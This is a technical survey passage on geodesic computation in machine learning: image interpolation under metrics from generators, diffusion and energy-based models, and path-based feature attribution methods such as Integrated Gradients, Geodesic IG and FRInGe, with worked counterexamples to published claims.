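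The newest solver learns a coordinate system. Cunningham (2026), in *Learning Normal Coordinates on Riemannian Manifolds with Flow Charts*, trains an invertible network to produce normal coordinates around any chosen base point. In these coordinates, geodesics through the base point are straight lines, as on a world map centred on one city that shows the correct direction and distance from that city to everywhere else. The training loss needs no precomputed geodesics. If z is a point's position in the learned coordinates, e is z scaled to length 1, and g is the metric in these coordinates, the loss averages

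eᵀge + eᵀg⁻¹e − 2

over many points. It is never negative, and on a suitable region around the base point it is zero exactly when the coordinates are normal. The trained network then gives the geodesic from the base point to another input by drawing a straight line in the new coordinates and mapping it back.

Cunningham tested this on sixteen geometries with 2 to 30 dimensions, twelve with known formulas for their geodesics and four derived from data. Networks trained for a single base point predicted the geodesic's initial velocity, which also determines its length, with relative errors below 0.0032 on average. Networks trained on many base points answered queries at comparable accuracy, with a median speed-up of 60 times over a Gaussian-process solver and 72 times over GEORCE. These speed-ups exclude training, which ran for up to two million steps, so the approach saves time overall only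 when there are many queries under the same metric. For the data-derived geometries, the reference solutions came from a Gaussian-process solver, so the errors there are relative to another approximation.

The method is harder to apply to image explanations because it works only for local queries, within the region around a point where geodesics from that point have not yet met again, and a photograph and a black baseline are far apart. Cunningham found it difficult to extend to images in early experiments. It may be more promising as preparation for another solver. On a 30-dimensional geometry derived from molecular data, running GEORCE in the learned coordinates reduced GEORCE's error from 8.81 to 1.47 per cent with 4 intermediate points, and from 1.35 to 0.23 per cent with 32.

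### Checking the curve

A solver always returns something, and its output looks the same whether or not it has converged. These checks catch most failures:

1. Compare the length with the lower bound, |f(b) − f(a)| or 2 arccos(Σ √(p_c q_c)). A Fisher length below the bound means that there are too few waypoints, and a length close to it means that little improvement is possible.
2. Compare the length with the straight line's, evaluating both at extra points between the waypoints. A longer curve means that the optimiser failed, or that it exploited gaps as in the strip example.
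3. Divide the longest step by the shortest, including damping. The ratio should be close to 1.
4. Double the number of waypoints and optimise again. The length and the route should hardly change.
5. Restart from different initial curves and compare the results.

A curve of minimal energy must have constant speed, but this is a weak test because any curve can be reparametrised to have constant speed. *Short and Straight* makes it a central test. On an MNIST autoencoder, the paper compared a straight latent line, a curve from a machine-learning method that minimises length, and its own numerical solution. Only the numerical solution kept its speed constant and satisfied the geodesic equation. The length-minimising curve may have failed only because length does not depend on speed, so it could have followed the right path at varying speed. A fair test would first reparametrise it to constant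 speed.

Doubling the waypoints also gives an estimate of the remaining error. Rygaard and Hauberg note that when a solver evaluates the metric at the start of each step, the error in the computed energy is proportional to 1/T. Cunningham found a similar pattern for GEORCE on a 30-dimensional sphere, where the error in the initial velocity was 14.44, 7.76, 4.14 and 2.16 per cent with 4, 8, 16 and 32 intermediate points, so each doubling roughly halved it. If a doubling changes the length by 3 per cent, about another 3 per cent of error is likely to remain.

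Running the solver again from different initial curves tests whether it has stopped at a local minimum. On a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, Rygaard and Hauberg found that the initial curve determined which way round the hole the result went, and that this was not always the shorter way. They recommend trying several initial curves and keeping the shortest result. In the strip example, the initial curve y = 0.6 sin(πx) already passes above the strip, so the solver can tighten it into the detour. For images, random bends mostly add noise, so routing the initial curve through a third image is better.

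If restarts produce curves of different lengths, the longer ones are local minima or have not converged. If the curves have the same length but follow different routes, the solver may be working correctly and the metric may not determine a unique curve. In that case, more iterations will not help, and choosing a route requires damping, a generator or some other assumption about which images the curve should pass through.

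## Reading the curve between two images

Once a solver has found a short curve between two images, the simplest way to use it is to view its waypoints in order. Each waypoint is an image, and the sequence shows what counts as a smooth change under the chosen metric. It is hard to know what the intermediate images should look like. Hénaff and Simoncelli avoided this problem by using pairs of images that differ by a known transformation, so they could compare the computed images with the true ones.

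### A test with a known answer

In one experiment, an image was shifted by 8 pixels, rotated by 4 degrees, or enlarged by 10 per cent. The shortest curve from the original to the changed copy was then computed in a network's representation. If the network represents the transformation as a smooth change, the images along the curve should show the picture gradually sliding, turning or growing. The size of the transformation matters, because any representation would pass this test for a tiny change and probably none would for a very large one.

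Where several curves were equally short, Hénaff and Simoncelli broke the tie by choosing the one whose images change least in pixel terms.

Suppose a bright dot moves across a row of three pixels, from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1). The correct middle frame is (0, 1, 0), but the shortest curve under pixel distance has the middle frame (½, 0, ½), which looks like a double exposure. Now suppose a network computes two features, the total brightness and the sum of each pixel's brightness times its position. They are (1, 1) at the start and (1, 3) at the end. The correct middle frame gives (1, 2), exactly halfway, but so does the double exposure, and the tie-break selects the double exposure because it is closer to both ends in pixel distance. Adding a third feature, the sum of squared brightnesses, rules out the double exposure, because this feature is 1 for both ends and the correct frame but ½ for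 the double exposure. With all three features, (0, 1, 0) is the only image with brightnesses between 0 and 1 that lies exactly halfway.

Wrong frames can therefore mean that a representation discards too little information, as raw pixels do, or too much, as the two features do. An older test, which searches for different images with the same representation, detects only the second fault. Raw pixels pass this test because different images always have different pixels.

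The representation was the third pooling layer of VGG16, then among the best image classifiers. This representation failed on all three transformations. The middle frames looked like double exposures, and the motion was jerky. Hénaff and Simoncelli blamed max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block and so halves the resolution without blurring first. According to sampling theory, this turns fine detail into false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing. They replaced max pooling with L2 pooling, which squares the values, blurs them over a 6 by 6 window and takes the square root. With this change, the frames came close to the true transformations.

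This is good evidence for their diagnosis, because they changed only the pooling. They suggested that retraining VGG16 with the new pooling could improve its object recognition, but they did not test this. The smooth frames therefore describe a modified network whose accuracy they do not report. For explaining the original classifier, the double exposures are the correct result, even if they look unattractive.

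Hénaff and Simoncelli also tested whether deep layers do better only because each unit covers a larger part of the image. They widened the pooling in the first two stages, to 36 and 18 pixels, so that units in all three stages covered roughly equal areas. The deeper stages still produced better frames. They also took five frames from the film *Melancholia* and computed a curve from the first to the last through the modified network. The curve reproduced most of the camera movement, but the woven back of a chair slid the wrong way. The weave had moved by more than half the width of its repeating pattern, so the end frames did not determine its direction.

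They say that an invertible linear change of the representation, such as doubling one feature, leaves the geodesics unaffected. This is true if real images can produce every point on the straight line between the two representations, since the line stays straight. Otherwise the shortest curve has to leave the line, and doubling a feature can change which curve is shortest. Their measurements for a translation show a slight deviation from the line, so the claim is approximately right in that case.

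Later researchers have mostly worked in the other direction, starting from real video and asking how straight its path is in a representation. Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli reported in 2019 that human perception straightens natural videos, and Hénaff, Bai and colleagues reported in 2021 that the primary visual cortex does too. In 2024 Niu, Savin and Simoncelli used straightening as a training goal for networks. *GEOPHYS* (2026), a paper on physical plausibility, draws on this work.

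### Staying where the decoder is certain

Nothing in these experiments keeps the frames realistic, apart from the network's own representation. A generator helps, but it can produce poor images from latent codes far from those of the training images. The decoder of a VAE offers a way to detect such codes. For each code z it computes a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every pixel, and a random image from it is

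g(z) = μ(z) + σ(z) ⊙ ε

where ε is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The Jacobian of g is J_μ + diag(ε)J_σ. Multiplying it by its transpose gives four terms. The two mixed terms contain ε once and average to zero, while the last contains ε², which averages to 1. The expected pullback metric is therefore

G = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

Arvanitidis and colleagues introduced this approach in *Latent Space Oddity* and reported much better distances and interpolations.

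The variance term adds length to a curve that enters a region where the decoder is uncertain. Suppose a decoder for MNIST digits has a σ of 0.1 for every pixel near the training codes and 1 in a gap between two clusters of them. Entering the gap changes σ by 0.9 in each of the 784 pixels, which adds a length of 0.9 × √784 = 25.2. Leaving it adds the same length, so the total is at least 50.4. For comparison, turning a completely black image completely white adds a length of only 28. A curve around the gap will usually be shorter than one through it.

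The term measures changes in σ, not σ itself, so it adds nothing inside a wide gap where σ is constant and won't push out a curve that starts there. It also works only if σ increases away from the data. Arvanitidis and colleagues found that the generators of the time estimated variance poorly, and proposed a new architecture to correct this. StyleGAN has no σ, so metrics for it cannot include the term.

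### How different are latent geodesics from straight lines?

In *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, Shao, Kumar and Fletcher used only the decoder's mean. They trained a VAE on points from a saddle-shaped surface. Between two distant points, the geodesic was about 35 per cent shorter than the curve the decoder produced from a straight latent line. They then trained VAEs with 32 latent coordinates on CelebA (celebrity portraits) and SVHN (house numbers). The geodesics in these models were only slightly shorter, and the images along them looked much like those along the straight lines.

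They also tested whether geodesic distance groups similar images better than straight latent distance does. Their score is 1 minus the share of the total squared distance that lies between images with the same label, so a higher score means tighter groups. For portraits in four groups of 100, geodesic distance scored 0.778 and straight distance 0.764, while a distance unrelated to the labels would score about 0.752. For house numbers in ten groups of 50, the scores were 0.9025 and 0.9021, and an unrelated distance would score about 0.902. Both distances are hardly better than chance for the house numbers. For the portraits, both are slightly better than chance, geodesic distance by about 0.026 and straight distance by about 0.012.

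Shao and colleagues conclude that the surfaces of generated images have surprisingly little curvature, and that straight latent lines are therefore close to geodesics. But low curvature does not imply this. A flat sheet of paper has no curvature, yet if we describe its points by distance and angle from a corner, a straight line between two pairs of these coordinates is generally an arc or a spiral on the paper. Their direct comparison of lengths and images is better evidence, though it covers one VAE architecture and two datasets. Their result is compatible with that of Arvanitidis and colleagues, because without the variance term nothing forces a curve around gaps in the data. Anyone who presents a latent geodesic as an explanation should show the straight latent line next to it, because if the two look alike, the metric has contributed almost nothing to the frames.

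### Metrics from diffusion models

Diffusion models now produce better images than VAEs. They learn to remove noise from images in steps by estimating the score, the gradient of the log probability density of noisy images. A noisy image has as many coordinates as a clean one, so these models have no small latent space and no decoder Jacobian of the usual kind for pulling back a metric.

Some researchers have used the density instead. A method called GeodesicDiffusion makes steps longer where the density of noisy images is low, so its geodesics pass through regions of high density. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, object that the most probable images tend to be over-smoothed, with less texture than real photographs. Density indicates where the data are concentrated, but not in which directions the data manifold extends. They propose

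G = JᵀJ

where J is the Jacobian of the score, a square matrix that can have full rank.

For example, suppose the data form a long, narrow band in the plane, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 along x and 0.1 along y. The score is (−x, −100y), so J has −1 and −100 on its diagonal. Under the score metric, a step across the band is therefore 100 times as long as a step of the same Euclidean length along it. The geodesic between (−1, 0.1) and (1, 0.1) is the straight line y = 0.1. A metric based on inverse density would bend the curve toward y = 0, where the density is about 1.65 times as high. With images, the frames can stay as typical or as unusual as the two originals under the score metric, while the density metric makes the middle frames more typical.

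Azeglio and Bernardo proposed a metric that lengthens steps along the score and leaves all others at their ordinary length. Saito and Matsubara point out that this covers only one of the directions that lead off the data manifold. An image may have tens of thousands of coordinates but only a few hundred directions along the manifold, so nearly all directions lead off it.

In practice the curve runs through noisy images. The method adds noise to both originals by a reversible procedure, finds the curve that changes the score least, and removes the noise from each waypoint. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that working directly with clean images gave poor results, and suggests that the score is too rugged there because the model has memorised individual training images. Since the diffusion model denoises every waypoint, a realistic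 frame may be due more to the denoising than to the curve. Saito and Matsubara compare their geodesics with simpler curves and report more natural transitions on synthetic data, photographs and video frames. Video is the most useful of these tests because the generated frames can be compared with the real intermediate ones.

### Metrics from energy-based models

An energy-based model is a network that assigns each input a number, its energy, with low values for likely inputs. (This energy has nothing to do with the energy of a curve.) Bethune, Vigouroux and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Energy, Find the Path*, derive two metrics from such a model. One multiplies the identity matrix by a rescaled version of the energy E, the other by

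1 / (α exp(−E) + β)

which is roughly the inverse of the probability density. They choose the constants so that the factor is about 1 near the data and 1,000 in empty regions, where a step is therefore about 32 times as long. Both metrics treat all directions alike.

Bethune and colleagues' test with rotated letters resembles Hénaff and Simoncelli's, since the true intermediate frames are known rotations. Over 1,000 curves, both new metrics followed the rotation more closely than two older ones, LAND and RBF, which estimate density from distances to training examples or cluster centres. Curves under the older metrics sometimes passed through other letters. The latent space made the task easier, because they had trained it to place similar angles close together.

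The experiment on photographs used 50,000 curves from cats to dogs in the latent space of a VAE. It measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in the features of an image network. Lower values mean a closer match.

| Curve from cat to dog | FID of the frames |
| --- | --- |
| Straight latent line | 42.47 |
| Geodesic, LAND metric | 39.17 |
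| Geodesic, RBF metric | 37.98 |
| Spherical interpolation, an arc instead of a line | 32.67 |
| Geodesic, inverse density from the energy-based model | 16.47 |

The metric proportional to the energy also did better than spherical interpolation. These results weaken the objection about over-smoothing, at least in this latent space, because over-smoothed frames would normally have a high FID. But, as Bethune and colleagues acknowledge, FID evaluates frames one at a time. A sequence that jumped between unrelated photographs of real cats and dogs would score very well.

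The speed of the change can also mislead a viewer. A geodesic has constant speed only under its own metric, so the frames change faster where the metric assigns a shorter length to the same change. Bethune and colleagues trained a model on letters that were mostly near upright, and the letters along its geodesics turned fastest near upright. This reflects how many such letters were in the training data, but a viewer might take it as a sign that the model is insensitive to small tilts.

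### Four geometries with the same generator

With a fixed generator, one can change the metric alone and see what difference it makes. Zaher and colleagues did this in their 2026 paper, with StyleGAN2 and the same pairs of end images for four kinds of curve:

- The straight latent line produced animals of ambiguous class, warped shapes and deformed textures in the middle of the sequence.
- The curve that minimises pixel error produced incoherent blends of the two images.
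- A metric from the features of a standard ResNet-50 gave more meaningful frames, but parts of the image faded, the lighting shifted and the class changed abruptly.
- The same layers of a robust ResNet-50, one trained to resist adversarial examples, gave smooth transitions.

The fading under the standard network resembles the double exposures that Hénaff and Simoncelli saw ten years earlier, even though the frames now come from a strong generator. Restricting the frames to images a generator can produce therefore does not make up for an unsuitable representation.

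The evidence for this ranking in the main text is visual. It consists of rows of images, and so does the repetition with StyleGAN3 in the appendix. Readers can see the faults in the examples, but not how often they occur. The appendix does contain one relevant measurement, for curves between an image and the counterfactual that the paper's method finds for it. It uses LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, and R-LPIPS, a version based on a robust network. The average step between neighbouring frames was:

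| Curve | LPIPS per step | R-LPIPS per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight latent line | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Spherical interpolation | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Robust geodesic | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The differences are large, but the measurement omits the pixel metric and the standard ResNet-50, so it supports the claim that the robust geodesic beats simple interpolation but provides no evidence that robust features beat standard ones. R-LPIPS is also biased towards the robust geodesic, because a solver that minimises change in one robust network's features will probably do well on a score computed from another's.

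The average step also does not measure smoothness, because it is the same for ten steps of 0.07 as for a single jump of 0.7 followed by nine identical frames. The largest step would be more informative. The value for the straight line is also surprisingly high. In the same setting, the average LPIPS distance between an input and its counterfactual is 0.24, so a typical step along the line would be about twice as large as the distance between its endpoints. This can happen if the line passes through badly distorted images, but it would be worth checking on individual examples.

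### The generator's habits or the classifier's

None of these four curves depends on the classifier that Zaher and colleagues set out to explain, and neither do curves under metrics from VAEs, diffusion models or energy-based models. It may be useful to plot the classifier's output along the frames, but the frames alone are not evidence about the classifier.

Even a metric taken from the classifier has limited influence on the curve. If the cat in the first image has a closed mouth and the dog in the last has an open one, the mouth has to open somewhere along the curve, whether or not the classifier responds to mouths. The metric can affect only when the mouth opens, how fast, and what else changes temporarily. The generator may restrict even this. Suppose it has a single latent coordinate z that sets both the ear shape and the mouth opening to z, because the two always occurred together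 in its training data. Then every direct curve from z = 0 to z = 1 shows the ears and mouth changing in step, whether the classifier uses only ears or only mouths.

Several controls would help separate the two influences. The easiest is to keep the generator and the end images but take the metric from an untrained copy of the classifier. Anything in the frames that stays the same does not depend on what the classifier has learned. To be attributed to training, the difference between the trained and untrained versions also has to exceed the difference between restarts of the solver.

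A stronger control uses two classifiers with a known difference. One could train the first on photographs in which a coloured mark in the corner predicts the label, and the second on photographs in which the mark appears at random. The generator must be able to add or remove the mark independently of the animal. If both end images lack the mark, but it appears along the first classifier's curve and not along the second's, the curve reflects something about the classifier. If the two curves look the same, the method has failed to reveal a dependence that the experimenter built in.

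One can also keep the classifier and replace the generator. Zaher and colleagues partly did this for their robust metric by repeating their work with StyleGAN3. But StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 are closely related and were trained on the same kinds of photographs, so they may share biases. A diffusion model trained on different data would be a better test.

Finally, the frames suggest hypotheses one can test without a curve. If the mouth opens just as the predicted class changes, one can edit the original photograph so that only the mouth opens, then run the classifier again. If the prediction stays the same, the open mouth alone did not cause the change, though it may still matter in combination with the ears.

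## Feature attribution along paths set by the explained model

The images along a curve suggest which changes affect a classifier's prediction, but not how much each pixel contributes to it. Path attribution measures these contributions, but the result depends on the path, and some researchers use the model they are explaining to determine it.

### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Like the metric's eigenvectors, the gradient at the input misses a dependence where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit for an output that it has raised from 0 to 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients (IG), instead averages the gradient over the straight line from the baseline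 b to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature moves:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ ∂_i f(b + t(x − b)) dt

In the example, with b = 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and x changes by 2, so the score is 1.

The same idea works for any curve γ from the baseline to the input:

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂_i f(γ(t)) γ_i′(t) dt

On a straight line, γ_i′ is the constant x_i − b_i, which gives the IG formula again. By the chain rule, the sum of ∂_i f(γ) γ_i′ over all features is the rate at which f changes along the curve, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(b). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

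In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues report using 20 to 300 points. The difference between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the output measures the numerical error. It doesn't measure how good the choice of path was, because the difference would be zero for every path if the integral were computed exactly.

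Some methods keep the straight line but give more weight to the gradients on part of it. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) points out that completeness then fails in general. With a weight of 2t at time t, the score for f(x) = x between 0 and 1 is still 1, but for f(x) = x² it is 4/3.

### How the path moves credit

Take f(x, y) = (1 + x)y, with baseline (0, 0) and input (0, 1). On the straight line x never moves and the partial derivative with respect to y is always 1, so x gets 0 and y gets 1. Another path goes along the x axis to (1, 0), up to (1, 0.5), and back to (0, 1) along the curve where f = 1:

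| Part of the path | Change in f | Credit to x | Credit to y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5) to (0, 1), along f = 1 | 0 | −ln 2 ≈ −0.69 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Whole path | 1 | −0.69 | 1.69 |

Both sets of scores satisfy completeness. The output never falls on either path, so both are also shortest curves under the rank-1 metric ∇f∇fᵀ. If the second path goes out to x = 9 before it turns up, it is still a shortest curve, but the scores become −2.30 and 3.30. Choosing a shortest curve under this metric therefore does not determine the attribution. In this example, damping the metric selects the straight line, because f rises along it at a constant rate and no other curve has a shorter Euclidean length.

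Even among well-established methods, the choice of how to divide credit is partly a matter of taste. For min(x, y), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to x, because x is smaller than y all along the straight line between them. The Shapley value switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every order, which gives ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

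The 2017 paper justifies the straight line by symmetry. If swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, they should get equal scores. The paper claimed that IG is the only path method that guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove corrected versions. One covers only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, and also requires that changing a feature's units not change its score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts the agreement between several sets of axioms in IG's favour, but notes that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

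These theorems therefore do not rule out a path that depends on the model, but scores along such a path are generally not additive. With a fixed path, the scores for f + g are the scores for f plus the scores for g. When the model sets the path, the path for f + g may differ from the paths for f and g.

### Geodesic IG

Salek and Enguehard's Geodesic IG replaces IG's straight line with a geodesic under a metric derived from the explained model. To show why this is needed, they trained a small network to separate half-moons, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, until its output was nearly flat on each side of a steep boundary. Points deep inside the same crescent then have almost the same output, so one would expect similar scores. But with the baseline at (−0.5, −0.5), IG gives some of these points a large positive score for one coordinate and a large negative score for the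 other.

This can happen when the straight line runs along the boundary instead of across it. Suppose the gradient there is (10, −10). A step of 0.1 in both coordinates leaves the output unchanged, but the first coordinate gets an attribution of 1 and the second gets −1. A step across the boundary at a right angle, 0.1 in the first coordinate and −0.1 in the second, raises the output by 2, and each coordinate gets an attribution of 1.

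They also criticize how IG scores black objects. IG multiplies by x_i − b_i, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets a score of zero. In one of their photographs, this makes black jets appear unimportant. A curved path can give such pixels a nonzero score, but only by brightening them on the way and darkening them again, as x does in the example above. The size of the score depends on how far the path deviates from the straight line.

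Salek and Enguehard found paths with the graph search for half-moons and with the variational heuristic for images. The heuristic starts from waypoints on the straight line and learns a mean displacement and a spread for each. Its energy favors paths that stay close to the line and avoid places where the gradient is large. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that this energy is not the length of the curve, so the result is not exactly a geodesic.

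Two formulas in the current version of the paper do not match its description. The first computes scores along a path of several segments. It multiplies the summed gradients by x_i − b_i, the displacement over the whole path, when it should multiply each segment's gradient by that segment's displacement. For f(x) = x between 0 and 1, cut into ten segments, the printed formula gives a score of 10 instead of 1. It would also give zero to every pixel with the same value in the baseline and the input, which is the fault of IG that the method is meant to correct. The definition in the paper's theorem has the right form, and the heatmaps for black objects presumably come from it.

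The second formula is the energy that the heuristic minimises:

E = Σ ( |γ_i − γ_i⁰| − β |∇f(γ_i)| )

Here γ_i⁰ is the original position of waypoint i on the straight line, and β sets the balance between the two terms. With a positive β, minimising E favours large gradients, although the text says this term should push the path away from them. A plus sign would match that description. The paper alone does not show which sign the code uses.

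Even with a plus sign, no term in the energy links one waypoint to the next. The energy adds no extra penalty when two neighbours move off the line in opposite directions, so a jagged path can have the same energy as a smooth one. Salek and Enguehard found that the ends of the path also drifted toward nearby points with lower gradients, so they added a penalty on the first and last tenths of the path to hold the ends in place.

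### Results on half-moons and photographs

For half-moons, Salek and Enguehard ranked the points by the sum of their absolute scores and computed purity, the share of the top half that the network assigns to class 1. They repeated this with noise levels from 0.05 to 0.65 and took the area under the curve of purity against noise level. The maximum area is 0.60 and random scores give about 0.30, so an area of 0.531 corresponds to an average purity of about 0.89.

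For photographs, they explained a ConvNeXt image classifier on 100 random images from Pascal VOC 2012, with a black baseline. They hid the highest-scoring pixels, from 1 to 65 per cent of them, and recorded how far the probability of the class dropped (comprehensiveness) and how low its log-odds went. Higher is better in every column except the last:

| Method | Purity, half-moons | Comprehensiveness, photographs | Log-odds, photographs | Seconds per photograph |
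| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geodesic IG, graph | 0.531 | – | – | – |
| Geodesic IG, heuristic | 0.504 | 0.27 | 1.44 | about 840 |
| Occlusion | 0.520 | 0.19 | 1.16 | about 30 |
| IG | 0.487 | 0.21 | 1.25 | about 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.328 | 0.21 | 1.28 | under 1 |
| Guided IG | 0.361 | 0.20 | 1.18 | about 5 |
| Random scores | 0.299 | 0.16 | 0.86 | – |

Occlusion covers parts of the input and records how the output changes. Guided IG follows a path that depends on the model but uses no metric. It first moves the features whose partial derivatives are small.

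On half-moons, the graph version does only slightly better than occlusion, which needs no path. Enhanced IG, which searches the same kind of graph but measures connections by Euclidean length, scored 0.470, below plain IG. The gain therefore seems to come from the network's gradients and not from the graph. But purity is a lenient test of attribution, because a method could score very well by splitting each point's change in output equally between the two coordinates.

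The results on photographs support Geodesic IG more strongly. Its comprehensiveness is 0.11 above random, compared with 0.05 for IG. But the paper gives no confidence intervals, on the grounds that each image takes about 14 minutes. It states that the differences are large enough to be meaningful with 100 images, but showing this would require an estimate of how much the results vary between images. Log-odds improve by 12.5 per cent over the next best method, from 1.28 to 1.44. The paper's figure of 15 per cent fits a comparison with IG's 1.25. Salek and Enguehard did not tune the heuristic on these photographs, so tuning might improve the results.

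### The no-cancellation theorem

The half-moons problem led Salek and Enguehard to propose a new requirement, which they call No-Cancellation Completeness:

Σ |A_i| = |f(x) − f(b)|

The requirement forbids positive and negative scores that offset each other. By their theorem, if f is continuously differentiable and its gradient is nonzero along the path except perhaps at isolated points, the requirement holds if and only if the path is a geodesic under the rank-1 metric. Neither direction is true. The two counterexamples below do not come from a published critique, but both are short enough to check by hand.

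Let f(x, y) = 2x − y, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The partial derivatives are 2 and −1 everywhere, and each coordinate rises by 1 in total, so every path gives the scores 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by 1. The straight line is a shortest curve because f rises steadily along it, but the scores still partly cancel. Damping does not prevent this, since the damped metric is constant and its geodesic is the straight line for every ε.

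In the other direction, a path can meet the requirement without being a geodesic. Let f(x, y) = x + y, with the same two points. Every path gives the scores 1 and 1, which add up to the change in output, so nothing cancels. Consider the path that runs along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (0.75, 0.75), back to (0.25, 0.25), and on to (1, 1). The output rises by 1.5, falls by 1 and rises by 1.5, so the path has length 4 under the metric, while the shortest curves have length 2.

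Both failures come from the proof's claim that a geodesic under this metric always runs parallel to the gradient, without turning round. In the first example, the gradient is (2, −1), and a path from the origin parallel to it never reaches (1, 1). A shortest curve can reach that point because movement at right angles to the gradient has length zero under this metric. The proof also relies on the geodesic equation, which does not apply to a degenerate metric.

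The converse part of the proof is meant to show that a path without cancellation must be one of these steady gradient-following paths. It relies on the claim that if the integral for a feature has a definite sign, the integrand has that sign throughout. The path that doubles back is a counterexample, because the integral for x is 1 but the integrand is negative on the way back.

It is also doubtful that an explanation should satisfy the requirement. Suppose 2x − y is a credit score in which x is income and y is debt. Debt lowers the score, so −1 is its correct contribution. Salek and Enguehard compare cancellation to hidden offsetting transactions in a ledger, but here the positive and negative contributions are both real. Their half-moons example shows cancellation that the path creates, which a useful requirement would have to distinguish from cancellation in the function.

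A condition from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn comes closer to this. If f never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input, then the scores on every monotone path, including the straight line, are zero or positive, so they cannot cancel. The function x + y meets the condition between (0, 0) and (1, 1), while 2x − y does not, because raising y alone lowers it. The condition will rarely hold for an image classifier, since it requires that brightening any pixel from black never reduces the class score.

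Salek and Enguehard also argue that Geodesic IG gives symmetric features equal scores. The earlier example f(x, y) = xy contradicts this. The path through (1, 0), which gives y all the credit, is a shortest curve because the output never falls along it. The claim would hold if the geodesic were unique, because it would then be its own mirror image.

The measured results do not depend on the theorem, because purity and the masking scores evaluate the paths that the solvers actually found. Those paths may be useful even though the reason given for them is wrong. The proof also correctly shows that on a path that follows the gradient steadily uphill, each feature's contribution at every step is proportional to (∂_i f)², so contributions do not cancel. But such a path cannot also end at an input chosen in advance.

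### FRInGe: choosing the prediction at the far end

In FRInGe (Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients), Martino and Tschiatschek start at the input and move toward an image for which the classifier gives every class the same probability, so they don't have to choose a baseline image. They take this uniform prediction to represent "no information". A black image may not represent this, since a classifier can be quite confident about one.

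The path has two layers. The first is a route through predictions, the great-circle arc that is shortest under the Fisher metric. If ψ₀ and ψ₁ are the square roots of the starting and final probabilities and θ is the angle between them, the point at fraction α of the way is

s(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) ψ₀ + sin(αθ) ψ₁] / sin θ

and squaring its entries gives the probabilities. With three classes and a starting prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), for example, the prediction halfway to uniform is about (0.728, 0.136, 0.136). Simple averaging would give about (0.657, 0.172, 0.172).

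The second layer is a sequence of images whose predictions follow that route as closely as possible. FRInGe builds it as follows:

1. Place waypoints at equal distances along the arc.
2. At the current image, compute the gradient g of 1 − Σ √p_c s_c, which measures the gap between the current prediction p and the next waypoint s.
3. Solve (G + λI)v = g, where G is the pulled-back Fisher metric and λ the damping.
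4. Move from x to x − ηv, with η as large as the limits on the step allow.
5. Average the target logit's gradient at the two ends of the step, multiply it by the change in each pixel, and add the result to the scores.

At the end the method reverses the signs, because the path runs away from the input.

The third step shortens the move in directions to which the prediction is sensitive and lengthens it in other directions. If g has a component of 0.1 along each of two eigenvectors of G with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and λ is 0.001, the components of v are about 0.1 and 9.1. The damping keeps the second component from growing without limit as its eigenvalue approaches zero.

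Two caps limit each step, in addition to a fixed ceiling on η. The first limits the estimated change in the prediction to a KL divergence of τ, so η ≤ √(2τ / vᵀGv). It also sets the number of waypoints, since each step covers a Fisher length of about √(2τ). For 1,000 classes, the Fisher distance from a completely certain prediction to the uniform one is about 3.08. Covering it takes about 125 steps with the τ that Martino and Tschiatschek chose for ResNet-18. With their larger τ for ResNet-50, the path takes at most 42 steps, which helps explain why FRInGe ran faster on ResNet-50 than on the smaller network.

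The second cap limits the Euclidean length of the step. Where the classifier is certain, its prediction barely changes with the image, so the KL cap alone allows very long steps. In one example, the steps reached a length of about 50. The gradient can vary a lot over such a distance, so two evaluations give a poor estimate of its average. Adding a Euclidean cap reduced the step length to about 10.

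On ResNet-18, capping the Euclidean length of each step cut the average completeness error, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the target logit, from 7.8 to 1.1 per cent of that change. However, the cap generally made the predictions follow the waypoints less closely and end further from uniform. Even without the cap, ResNet-50's final predictions had an average divergence of 2.4 nats from the uniform one, which corresponds to a prediction spread evenly over about 88 of the 1,000 classes. With the cap, the average completeness error on ResNet-50 was 42 per cent.

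FRInGe therefore still has a baseline image, which is the last image on the path. This image varies with the input and does not always produce the reference prediction. The scores explain the difference between the input and this image, so anyone who presents them should also show the image and its prediction.

### Smoothing, and a cheaper variant

The equation in the third step also keeps the path from moving along directions in the metric's kernel, so the path uses only changes that affect the predictions. The gap in the second step depends on the image only through the logits, so g is a combination of the logits' gradients. Every G v is also such a combination, and therefore so is the solution v. In adversarial examples, changes of this kind are often hard to see. In an example from Martino and Tschiatschek, a related path that follows g directly spreads a ResNet-18 prediction over many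 classes while the image still looks almost the same, and the resulting attribution is speckled.

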